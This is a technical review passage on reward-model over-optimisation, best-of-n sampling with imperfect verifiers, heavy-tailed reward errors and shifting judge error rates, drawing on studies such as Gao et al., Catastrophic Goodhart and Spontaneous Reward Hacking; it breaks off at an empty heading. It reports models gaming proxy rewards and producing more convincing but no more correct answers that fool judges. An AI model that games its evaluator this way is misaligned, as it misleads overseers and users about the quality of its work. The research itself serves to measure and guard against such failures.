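In the Gaussian model, a worse evaluator slows the gains but never reverses them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured reversals systematically. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the human raters. The experiment ran as follows:

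1. The 6-billion-parameter "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher.
2. Gao and colleagues trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons.
3. They optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning.
4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

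The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gains:

- Best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different functional forms rather than deriving them. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a fit to existing data. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gains lasted longer.

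Gaussian theory explains the α term. For large n, the KL divergence is about log n − 1, so a gain of ρ√(2 log n) is roughly linear in d. The theory has no equivalent of the β term, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in training, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

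Gao and colleagues did not measure the horizontal axis for best-of-n but computed it from the idealised formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 10 nats at n = 60,000. The formula is only an upper bound when answers repeat, so the true curves may lie further to the left. One of the main conclusions was that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. This still holds, because a smaller true divergence for best-of-n would widen the difference. The values of α and β for best-of-n are less reliable, because they were fitted to a function of n rather than to a measured distance from the base model.

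The experiment used a gold reward model in place of human judges, so its curves show when that model's score falls, but not when people become less satisfied. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that different reward models may be substantially correlated. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, needless length counts as a gain, and the experiment understates over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. They found that more data raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, but found no simple rule for how α and β changed with the amount of data.

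### How much optimisation can the preference data support?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive such a rule for the largest possible gain. In their model, every possible answer has an independent Gaussian true reward with standard deviation σ, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. A developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers and may move at most K nats from the base model. No method can then gain more than

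σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof treats the two limits separately:

1. **The KL budget.** The base model chooses without knowing the rewards, so the reward of its choice is Gaussian. A standard inequality for KL divergence implies that moving K nats away raises the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. The smallest value of this expression is σ√(2K), the same limit that Mroueh proved for a known reward.
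2. **The comparisons.** M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which at most 2pM suit the prompt on average. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the method picks the highest of about 2pM Gaussian draws, which gives the logarithmic limit.

The limit also holds if the comparisons are noisy. Aouad and colleagues show that a method can come close to it. The method compares every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers, which reveals their full order, then takes a random group of about e^K suitable answers from this set and returns the best one. Its gain depends on log(p√(2M)) instead of log(1 + 2pM), because comparing every pair covers fewer answers.

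For very large M, this difference changes the gain by a factor of at most √2, but it matters more at ordinary sizes. With p = 1% and M = 300,000, the two logarithms are 2.0 and 8.7 nats, which correspond to about 20 and 16,000 draws under the idealised KL formula. The theory's advice to match the KL budget to the logarithm of the amount of data therefore leaves a wide range for n.

The model gives an upper bound on the gain but does not explain why gains reverse. Its proxy is each answer's expected true reward given the comparisons, so any increase in expected proxy score is an equal increase in expected true reward. A larger KL budget may therefore bring no further gain, but it can lower expected true reward only if the model's proxy is replaced by one that makes worse use of the data.

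The experiment used a similar design to that of Gao and colleagues, with newer models:

- The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion.
- A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chat dataset. Aouad and colleagues paired these answers to get 300 comparisons per prompt.
- They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.
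- They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n up to 8,192.

This peak grew roughly like √(log M), though log M fit nearly as well for the smallest proxy. The best-of-n axis again used the idealised KL formula, but this does not affect the peak, because the best n can be found without knowing the KL divergence.

Two features of the experiment make it hard to tell why the formula fits. The number of comparisons grew only because the number of prompts grew from 2 to 1,000, so the proxies also saw more varied prompts. The test prompts and their answers were new, but in the model, comparisons that involve none of a prompt's suitable answers give no gain. Aouad and colleagues use p as a rough stand-in for how well the data generalise, but nobody has measured it. They also checked the gold scores on four test prompts and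 found that all four distributions were skewed towards low scores, not Gaussian.

### What heavy-tailed errors change

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model the proxy score as true reward plus an independent error and study the average true reward of answers that score above a threshold. If the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with the true reward, this average returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and the true reward has no upper limit, the average grows without bound.

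*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where the true reward is bounded. A very high score may come from a good answer with a large error, or from a bad answer with a slightly larger one. How well the score separates good answers from bad depends on how much rarer the slightly larger error is. For Gaussian errors, it becomes ever rarer relative to the smaller one as the score rises, so extreme scores identify good answers. For Laplace errors, whose tails decay exponentially, the ratio of the two probabilities stays constant. For heavy-tailed errors, the two become about equally likely, so the score gives almost no information about whether the answer is good.

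Suppose 20% of answers are right, and each answer's score is 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong, plus an error. The table shows the chance that an answer with a given score is right.

| Score | Gaussian error (standard deviation 1) | Laplace error (scale 1) | Student-t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 40% | 43% |
| 4 | 89% | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 40% | 27% |
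| 100 | nearly 100% | 40% | 21% |

As n grows, best-of-n returns answers with higher scores. Its accuracy therefore approaches 100% with Gaussian errors, levels off at 40% with Laplace errors, and falls back towards 20% with Student-t errors.

When a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, the eventual decline in gains can come too late to matter. In simulations by Gui, Shao and colleagues, gains had clearly declined by n = 512 when the errors followed a Student-t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. Errors with 30 degrees of freedom are also heavy-tailed, but gains were still rising at n = 512.

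Heavy tails also weaken a KL limit as a safeguard in reinforcement learning. Suppose the base model's proxy score exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x of at least 1, so its average score is 2. A policy that scores above 10,000 once in 1,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the base model, averages about 22 with a KL divergence of only about 0.01 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, and its true reward need not be any better than the base model's.

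Best-of-n cannot exploit this loophole, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely. The base model gives answers scoring above 10,000 once in 100 million draws, so raising their share to one in 1,000 takes best-of-n at least 100,000 draws and more than 10 nats of KL divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the gain in score from best-of-n is at most of order (log n)^(1/θ) when the score's tails decay at least as fast as e^(−x^θ). For θ = 2, this is the familiar √(log n). The bound does not cover tails as heavy as 1/x². It also applies only to the score that best-of-n maximises, so true reward can still fall back to the average at large n.

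### Declines without heavy tails

Gaussian errors can also reverse the gains if they are larger for bad answers than for good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Let right answers have Gaussian scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers μ_w and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls towards zero. The two highest scores are about equal when

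n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

If right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1, the crossover comes near n = 3,000 when wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, and near n = 7 when it is 1.5. These values of n are rough because the formula uses the approximation √(2 log n) and ignores how common right answers are.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the larger variance. They take this as a sign that over-optimisation may be frequent. The inference depends on the assumption that scores are Gaussian, because very low scores can increase variance as much as very high ones. Wrong answers range from near misses to gibberish, and gibberish with very low scores raises the variance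 without adding any of the high scores that best-of-n selects.

### What measurements of the tails show

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one, Starling 7B, gave close to Gaussian scores to 16,000 answers from a chat model. The evidence about the shape of its score distribution was ambiguous for sequences of random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the original policy and raised the average score by only about 0.02, so they found no way to exploit this reward model at low KL divergence.

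When scores are light-tailed, the errors usually are too, but Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors are probably not independent of the true reward, and their positive results require independence. A sample of 16,000 also provides little evidence about answers that appear once in a million draws.

Gui, Shao and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring answers were right. They compared 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all involving Python programming problems, answers in the top eighth of scores were less accurate than the average answer. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, accuracy was highest with a single draw and fell 16.5 points. Scores that look light-tailed on chat answers therefore do not rule out a decline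 in accuracy on programming problems.

How often a reward model ranks a right answer above a wrong one predicted these failures almost as well as the accuracy of the top eighth. At n = 32, best-of-n usually selects from the top few per cent of scores, where a general measure of ranking may still be informative. The data include only 32 answers per prompt, so a crossover near n = 3,000 would not be visible in them. The rare failures here are therefore compatible with the frequent ones that Yano and colleagues expect at larger n.

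## What does a fallible pass-or-fail check do to repeated sampling?

A verifier that only accepts or rejects answers produces no extreme scores for best-of-n to select. If the method returns one of the accepted answers at random, drawing more answers to a given problem never lowers the chance of success, no matter how often the verifier is wrong. But that chance can level off far below pass@n.

### The success formula

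Suppose the base model solves a problem with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share τ of right answers (its true-positive rate) and a share f of wrong ones (its false-positive rate). Iyengar derives the probability that best-of-n returns a right answer, counting it as a failure if the verifier accepts nothing. For a single base model, the derivation goes as follows:

1. A draw is both right and accepted with probability a = τp, and both wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The verifier therefore accepts a draw with probability s = τp + f(1 − p).
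2. Picking an accepted answer at random is equivalent to shuffling the pool and returning the first answer that the verifier accepts.
3. The verifier accepts at least one of n draws with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n.
4. The first accepted answer is right with probability a/s, wherever it comes in the order.

The probability of success is therefore

(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^n]

As n grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the probability of success approaches a/s. This limit is the precision ceiling, the share of accepted answers that are correct.

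If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each draw, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, then each draw has a 9% chance of being a right answer that passes and a 9% chance of being a wrong answer that passes. Half of the answers that pass are therefore wrong on average, so best-of-n can't succeed more than 50% of the time. With ten draws, it succeeds 43% of the time, while pass@10 is 65%. With a hundred draws, pass@100 is above 99.99%, but best-of-n succeeds only 50% of the time.

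The formula does not require the verifier's mistakes to be random. A test suite gives the same program the same verdict every time, but the programs are sampled at random, so f is the probability that a wrong sample passes the suite.

If a verifier rejects half of all right answers but never accepts a wrong one, best-of-n can still reach 100% accuracy, but it needs about twice as many draws to get there. False acceptances cause a loss of accuracy that more draws can't make up for.

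### Where the perfect-verifier theory is nearly right

At small n, the ceiling hardly matters if false acceptances are rare, because they lower the chance of success by at most n × f. Iyengar proves this bound by comparing two verifiers on the same shuffled pool. Both give the same verdicts on right answers, but only one ever accepts wrong answers. Their results can differ only if that verifier accepts a wrong answer, which happens with probability at most n × f.

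In the example, false acceptances lower the success rate by 18 percentage points at ten draws. If the verifier accepted 0.1% of wrong answers instead of 10%, they would lower it by about 0.2 points.

This proof compares against a verifier with the same true-positive rate, not against pass@n itself. Even if f is zero, rejecting 10% of right answers lowers success at ten draws from 65% to 61%. An eleventh draw recovers nearly all of that loss.

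### The ceiling is lowest on the hardest problems

The same verifier has a different ceiling on each problem, because the odds that an accepted answer is right equal the odds that a single draw is right multiplied by τ/f. The table shows the ceiling for a true-positive rate of 90%.

| Solve rate | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
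| 1% | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

This matters for the power laws in pass@n, because the gains at large n come from problems with solve rates around 1/n. Once n passes roughly 1/f, the newly solvable problems have solve rates below the false-positive rate f, and most of the answers the verifier accepts on them are wrong. If the false-positive rate is 1% on every problem, most of the predicted gains beyond a few hundred draws would not be real.

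*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured the effect by randomly reversing a reliable grader's verdicts on GSM8K. The base model, with about a billion parameters, solved 20.9% of problems in one draw. With 32 draws and the unaltered grader, it solved 77.2%, which equals pass@32. Success fell to 53.1% with 10% of verdicts reversed and to 28.7% with 30% reversed. Majority voting, which uses no grader, reached 45.5%, higher than the result with 30% of verdicts reversed.

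If every problem had a solve rate of 20.9%, the formula would give 70% instead of 53% at the 10% error rate. The ceiling is a concave function of the solve rate whenever τ exceeds f, so calculating it from the average solve rate overstates the average ceiling. Nearly a quarter of the problems also had no correct answer among the 32 draws.

The experiment also included a verifier that checked only the format of an answer. The success rate was 21.3%, practically the same as for a single draw. This check may have been perfectly reliable for format, but it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

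An average false-positive rate can also mislead, because the ceiling depends on how false positives are spread across problems. Iyengar ran 80,403 CodeContests programs against the public tests, using the full set of tests as ground truth. The public tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems but many on a few. Suppose the solve rate is 1%, the verifier accepts all right answers, and the average false-positive rate is 1%. If every problem has that rate, the ceiling is 50%. If a tenth of the problems have a rate of 10% and the rest have none, the average ceiling is 91%. When rates vary, success can also keep rising slowly for a long time, because problems with a very low but nonzero false-positive rate take many draws to reach their ceilings.

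### The bound from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as verifiers, then checked the accepted programs against much larger test suites. One task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

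The bound follows from precision, the fraction of a weak model's accepted programs that are correct. If a single sample from a strong model is correct more often than that, the weak model cannot catch up through resampling, no matter how many samples it draws. Several models' accepted programs were correct less often than a single sample from GPT-4o. The models are old, but the argument does not depend on which models are compared.

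Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is one minus the precision. Weaker models had higher rates. The odds formula explains how this can happen even if a stronger model's wrong programs pass more often. A model with a low solve rate produces fewer right programs, so wrong ones can still make up a larger share of those accepted. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

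They also asked how many draws are worthwhile if returning a wrong answer does harm and returning nothing does not. In their simple model for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and 42% are hard, with a solve rate of 13%. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The share of returned programs that are wrong rises from 16% with one draw to 28% with ten.

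Precision on each task does not change with n, but easy tasks mostly get an accepted program on the first draw. Later draws therefore mainly add accepted programs for hard tasks, where 63% of accepted programs are wrong. The best n in this model is 2 if a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, and 1 if it does twice as much harm.

Limiting the number of draws is best only because the developer does not know which tasks are hard. On a single task with a known solve rate, the expected value of another draw never changes sign, so it would be best either to make no attempt or to keep drawing until the tests accept a program.

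In the HumanEval data, when a wrong program was assumed to do four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best n was at most 5 for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. For some combinations of model and penalty for wrong answers, it was zero. Without such a penalty, success still rises or levels off as n grows, so the downturn in these curves depends on how much harm a wrong program does.

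### Gaps that the formula explains and gaps that it does not

Majority voting compares answers with each other instead of judging each one separately. With enough draws, it returns the model's most common answer to each problem, so its accuracy approaches the share of problems on which that answer is right. The large gap between majority voting and pass@n on MATH, 43% against 98% in Iyengar's analysis, is therefore not an example of the precision ceiling.

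The formula does apply to a test on SWE-bench Verified, where a language model judged patches written by a 32-billion-parameter coding agent. Accepting only patches that the judge gave a probability above 0.5 lowered the single-attempt success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. For n = 1, the formula reduces to τp, so the judge must have accepted about 77% of the correct patches. False acceptances don't contribute to this drop, because a wrong patch counts as a failure whether or not the judge accepts it. A developer who prefers no patch to a broken one might still want the filter.

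False rejections do less harm when there are more attempts, so a stricter threshold becomes worthwhile: it rejects more right answers but raises the ceiling on accuracy. Iyengar's planning method, which sets the threshold from a small labelled sample, accordingly used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

### Returning the answer with the top score

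Many verifiers produce a score before a pass-or-fail verdict, and a system can return the highest-scoring answer instead of a random accepted one. Iyengar proves that the success rate then converges to the precision at the top of the score range as n grows, if that precision has a limit. At large n, the average precision of accepted answers no longer affects the success rate.

The verifier described earlier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, on a problem with a 10% solve rate. Suppose it also gives each accepted answer a medium or high score and breaks ties at random. In one case, 50% of right answers and 0.5% of wrong ones score high. In another, 1% of both do.

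| n | Random accepted answer | Top score, first case | Top score, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 53% | 41% |
| 100 | 50% | 92% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 92% | 10% |

In the second case, a high score is no evidence that an answer is correct, so the success rate eventually falls back to that of a single draw. The verifier's true-positive and false-positive rates are the same in all three columns, so they can't be used to tell the columns apart. Predicting how well top-score selection works at large n requires measuring how often the very highest-scoring answers are right.

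Real scores show both patterns. Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak verifiers, reached 86–93% on MATH-500 with 4 to 64 answers, compared with about 81% for selection by model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Weaver reached about 43%, while selection with one judge call per answer reached 46–49%. With two or more attempts by the coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, returning the top-scoring patch beat every acceptance threshold that Iyengar tested.

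Pooling data across problems can also make a score look more useful than it is. On SWE-bench Verified, a randomly chosen right patch outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time when the two could be for different issues, but 75% when both were for the same issue. Easy issues tend to have higher scores, which helps to identify them but not to choose between patches for the same issue.

### The optimal-transport version

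Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, describe selection as moving probability from the base model's answers to those of a better policy. For a method that draws until the verifier accepts an answer, with no limit on how far it may move from the base model, they find that the chance of returning a wrong answer is

(1 − p) × (1 − pJ/s), where J = τ − f

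The difference J is called Youden's index. The expression simplifies to 1 − a/s, where a/s is the precision ceiling, so the two theories agree. In the running example, the method takes 5.6 draws on average and returns a wrong answer half the time.

Two verifiers with the same Youden's index can have different ceilings at the same solve rate. With an index of 0.8 and a solve rate of 10%, the ceiling is 100% if τ = 80% and f = 0, but 36% if τ = 100% and f = 20%.

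The transport theory adds a limit on the coverage coefficient. If the coefficient may not exceed 2, even the best permitted policy solves the example problem only 40% of the time. Sampling until the verifier accepts an answer has a coefficient of 5.6, which is over the limit. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore propose methods that sometimes return an answer the verifier would reject, to stay closer to the base model.

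### What near-perfect checkers leave unchecked

For formal proofs, where f is close to zero, the perfect-verifier theory remains accurate even at very large n. The checker may run out of time and reject a valid proof, but Stroebl and colleagues point out that drawing more samples can make up for that.

A proof checker verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended theorem. If a translation into Lean accidentally includes contradictory assumptions, the statement has a trivial proof, and the checker correctly accepts it. That acceptance is a false positive for someone who wants a proof of the original theorem.

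Checks of final answers have a similar gap, because a wrong argument can end in the right number. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts re-examined mathematical solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted as training data. They judged 28% to be false positives where it took two attempts to get an accepted solution, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. The increase fits the lower ceiling on harder problems. Two language models flagged much smaller shares of the same solutions as false positives, at most 24% in the hardest group.

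Judging written proofs directly is far less reliable than checking formal ones. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested model judges on solutions to Putnam competition problems, with thresholds meant to reject at most about 5% of valid solutions. When the judge voted 16 times on each whole solution, the threshold rejected none of the 58 invalid solutions. No stricter threshold met the target, because at least two of the 100 valid solutions used to set the threshold had received all 16 votes for rejection.

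Asking the judge to propose specific errors and then vote on each one worked much better. This method rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions but 2 of 50 valid ones. At those rates, the precision ceiling would be about 81% for a model that solves half its problems and 32% for one that solves a tenth.

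## Does the evaluator stay fixed?

The success formula for a pass-or-fail verifier assumes fixed true-positive and false-positive rates, and the regret bounds for best-of-n assume a fixed reward model error. But these numbers depend on both the evaluator and the answers it receives. Even if the evaluator's code and weights stay the same, they can change when another model writes the answers, when the problems get harder, or when the evaluator's input includes earlier rounds of a loop. They also change when a developer switches to a newer version of the evaluator, and a judge model can score the same answer differently on two calls.

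### Answers from a different model

Iyengar measured how often the original HumanEval tests accept wrong programs, using the larger HumanEval+ test suites as ground truth. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between a model's single-draw accuracy and this false-positive rate was 0.97. It was 0.95 across ten models on MBPP.

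The likely reason is that a weak model's wrong programs fail on ordinary inputs, which almost any test suite includes. A strong model's wrong programs may fail only on an unusual input, such as an empty list, which a short test suite can miss. Strong models also write wrong programs for fewer problems, and these may be the problems with the poorest tests.

Suppose a developer measures a false-positive rate of 1.5% with a weak model, then switches to a strong one that solves a problem 80% of the time. If the tests accept every correct program, the developer expects about 0.4% of accepted programs to be wrong. But if the strong model's false-positive rate is actually 31%, the share is 7%. Stroebl and colleagues found that the share can still be larger for a weak model. If a weak model solves the problem 5% of the time, 22% of its accepted programs are wrong, even at the 1.5% rate.

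The success formula still holds if the developer uses the new rate, so re-measuring that rate corrects the forecast, but it doesn't make the tests better at catching wrong programs.

For reward models with a threshold, re-measuring also makes it possible to reset the threshold for each generator. Iyengar compared answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, using 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's with 16 of the 19. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, this happened with only 9, about what chance would produce.

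The reward models had scored the larger model's answers higher overall, whether right or wrong, and raising the threshold cancels such a shift. A test suite has no threshold to raise, because a wrong program that passes every test gets the same result as a right one. The comparison covers only two generators from one family. Resetting the threshold also requires labelled answers from the new generator.

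A shift of this kind doesn't affect best-of-n if all n answers come from one model, because their order stays the same. But if the answers come from two models, the shift can push the stronger model's wrong answers above the weaker model's right ones.

The generator also changes if it learns from the evaluator's verdicts. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports an experiment in which Gemma-3-12B trained on grade-school mathematics problems with its own judgements as the reward. In three of five runs, one round of training raised the share of answers the model accepted from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two runs, the share accepted fell slightly. In the first run, at most 37% of accepted answers could have been correct before training, and at most 29% afterwards.

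The new answers also misled Qwen3-4B, a judge that had played no part in the training. Its false-positive rate rose from 34.5% to 61.7% in the same run. Re-measuring the original judge would reveal the problem, but switching to Qwen3-4B would not solve it. A verifier that solved each problem without seeing the candidate's solution kept a false-positive rate of about 0.5% when it supplied the reward. Persuasive writing can't influence a verifier that doesn't read it, but the verifier must be able to solve the problems itself.

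### Harder and easier problems

A judge model's error rates also vary between problems. Iyengar used eight language models as judges on GPQA and compared judging each answer once with taking a majority vote of nine calls. One prediction of the gain from the extra calls used the judges' average error rates over all problems, and the other paired each problem's candidate answers with the error rates on that problem. The table shows the gain in percentage points.

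| n | Measured gain | Predicted from average rates | Predicted problem by problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 64 | 4.8 | 10.0 | 4.6 |

Average rates overstated the gain by a factor of two to three. This can happen when extra judge calls remove wrong answers mainly on problems where the pool contains no right answer. Suppose a model solves half the problems 60% of the time and never solves the rest. A single judge call and a majority vote of nine independent calls both accept every right answer. On the solvable problems, both also accept half of the wrong answers. On the impossible problems, the single call accepts 30% of the wrong answers and the majority vote accepts 10%.

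With many draws, best-of-n succeeds on 75% of attempts at a solvable problem, whether it uses one evaluator call or nine. But the extra calls lower the average false-positive rate over all wrong answers from 36% to 21%, so a formula that uses these averages predicts that success on the solvable problems rises from 81% to 88%.

The value of extra calls also depends on the subject. On GPQA, the judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers with nine calls than with one. On MATH-500, the same judges accepted slightly more wrong answers with nine calls (53.4%) than with one (50.7%), and success hardly changed. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further calls mostly repeated the mistake.

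Judges also become less consistent on hard problems. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that, for two Qwen3 judges, a measure of instability in pairwise verdicts was 0.12 to 0.16 on easy items and 0.38 to 0.41 on hard ones. The measure barely changed with sampling temperature, so lowering the temperature would not have removed the difference.

When an evaluator scores answers, its error can depend on their quality. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared grades from 12 language models with human grades on 2,377 school essays. In two of four sets of English essays, the models became harsher relative to human raters as essay quality rose. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Subtracting a constant from every score cannot correct an error that varies with quality.

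The success formula still holds for each problem with that problem's own rates, but it fails when a developer uses rates averaged across problems instead. Re-measuring fixes this if the labelled sample resembles the problems the system will face and the analysis keeps each problem's rates separate. On SWE-bench Verified, where a judge model was more lenient on easy issues, modelling each issue's rates cut Iyengar's forecast error from 5.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

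### An evaluator that sees the earlier rounds

In a refinement loop, the evaluator may see its own earlier feedback and the answers that followed. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested whether this changes its judgement. They used 23 college application essays written by people, and the loop worked as follows:

1. A judge model read the essay and a rubric, wrote feedback, and gave scores from 1 to 10.
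2. An author model rewrote the essay using the feedback and the scores.
3. The new essay went back to the judge, until the author had revised it five times.

The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, played both roles. In each role, the model received either one or three previous rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 series of essays per model.

Pan and colleagues then had an offline judge and three human raters score every essay using the same rubric. The offline judge used the same model as the judge in the loop, but it saw one essay at a time and did not influence the revisions. No human rater saw two essays from the same series.

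With GPT-3.5, the in-loop judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over the revisions, the in-loop judge's scores rose and then levelled off at a high value, while human scores fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. Human and in-loop scores kept rising together only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, human scores stopped improving after one revision or later declined.

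The gap was clear when the author and judge were given the same number of previous rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. It was not statistically significant when they were given different numbers of rounds, even when the judge had three and the author had one. Shared history therefore seemed to matter more than the length of the history. But each combination had only 23 series, so a moderate gap could have gone undetected.

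GPT-4's in-loop scores were also higher than the human ones, but the human scores rose in the later rounds, so the two did not move in opposite directions. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less susceptible, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

They also suggest that the author and judge share blind spots because both are the same model. This can't be the whole explanation, because the offline judge was also the same model and its scores stayed close to the human raters'. The judge may have favoured essays because they were presented as revisions, or because they followed its advice. One could test this by giving the judge an unchanged essay again and telling it that the author had revised it.

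No one appears to have repeated this comparison directly with models from 2025 or 2026. In the closest recent study, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) ran a six-round revision loop on research proposals with a judge that saw each version without the earlier ones. Scores given inside the loop were no higher than scores from new calls on the same text (difference −0.08 in the study's units, 95% interval −0.30 to 0.15). Revisions guided by the judge also had no detectable advantage over generic revisions.

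These results agree with the behaviour of the offline judge in the older experiment. Zhang and Yang did not test a shared history, so the claim that it inflates scores still rests on results from GPT-3.5 and, more weakly, GPT-4. Those results don't establish whether current models have the same problem, or how severe it is if they do.

If shared history does inflate scores, theories that assume the evaluator has the same error rates in every round fail, including models of refinement with fixed correction rates. Re-measuring the judge on isolated essays would not help, since the judge in the GPT-3.5 experiment would have agreed well with people on that test. A developer would have to measure errors in each round of the loop, or start a new conversation for each evaluation so that the isolated test matches how the judge is used.

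### Repeated calls on the same answer

A judge model that samples its output can give the same answer different scores, and how much they differ depends strongly on the sampling temperature. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict over 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the standard deviation of five repeated scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the average scores ranked the 30 test items equally well at both temperatures.

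Averages over many answers are much more stable than individual scores. *ListQA* (2026) ran the judge GPT-OSS-120B five times on 9,045 answers from each of three models. Between 86% and 90% of answers received the same score every time, and no model's average varied by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. Small variations can still matter when models are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that the noise of its GPT-4o mini judge was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in its ranking.

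Best-of-n selects answers by their individual scores, so it favours answers that received a lucky one. Averaging scores over repeated calls could reduce the random variation between calls, which had a standard deviation of about 43 points in Sunkavalli's data on Portuguese essays scored from 0 to 1,000. It would not remove each judge's consistent disagreement with the other judges about particular essays, which had a standard deviation of about 59 points.

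Suppose these figures also described the errors on n answers to one prompt, and the answers' true quality varied by 59 points. With independent Gaussian errors, best-of-n would achieve 63% of a perfect evaluator's gain using one call per answer. Averaging very many calls per answer would raise this to 71%. The remaining 29% would be lost to errors that recur on every call. Setting the temperature to 0 would remove much of the random variation but not these recurring errors.

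The success formula still holds when verdicts are random if the verifier checks each answer once, because the measured false-positive rate already includes the randomness. That rate is too low if a loop submits the same answer several times. A wrong answer with a 10% chance of passing each check has a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten independent checks. For such a loop, the developer has to measure the chance of acceptance over the whole loop.

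### A new version of the evaluator

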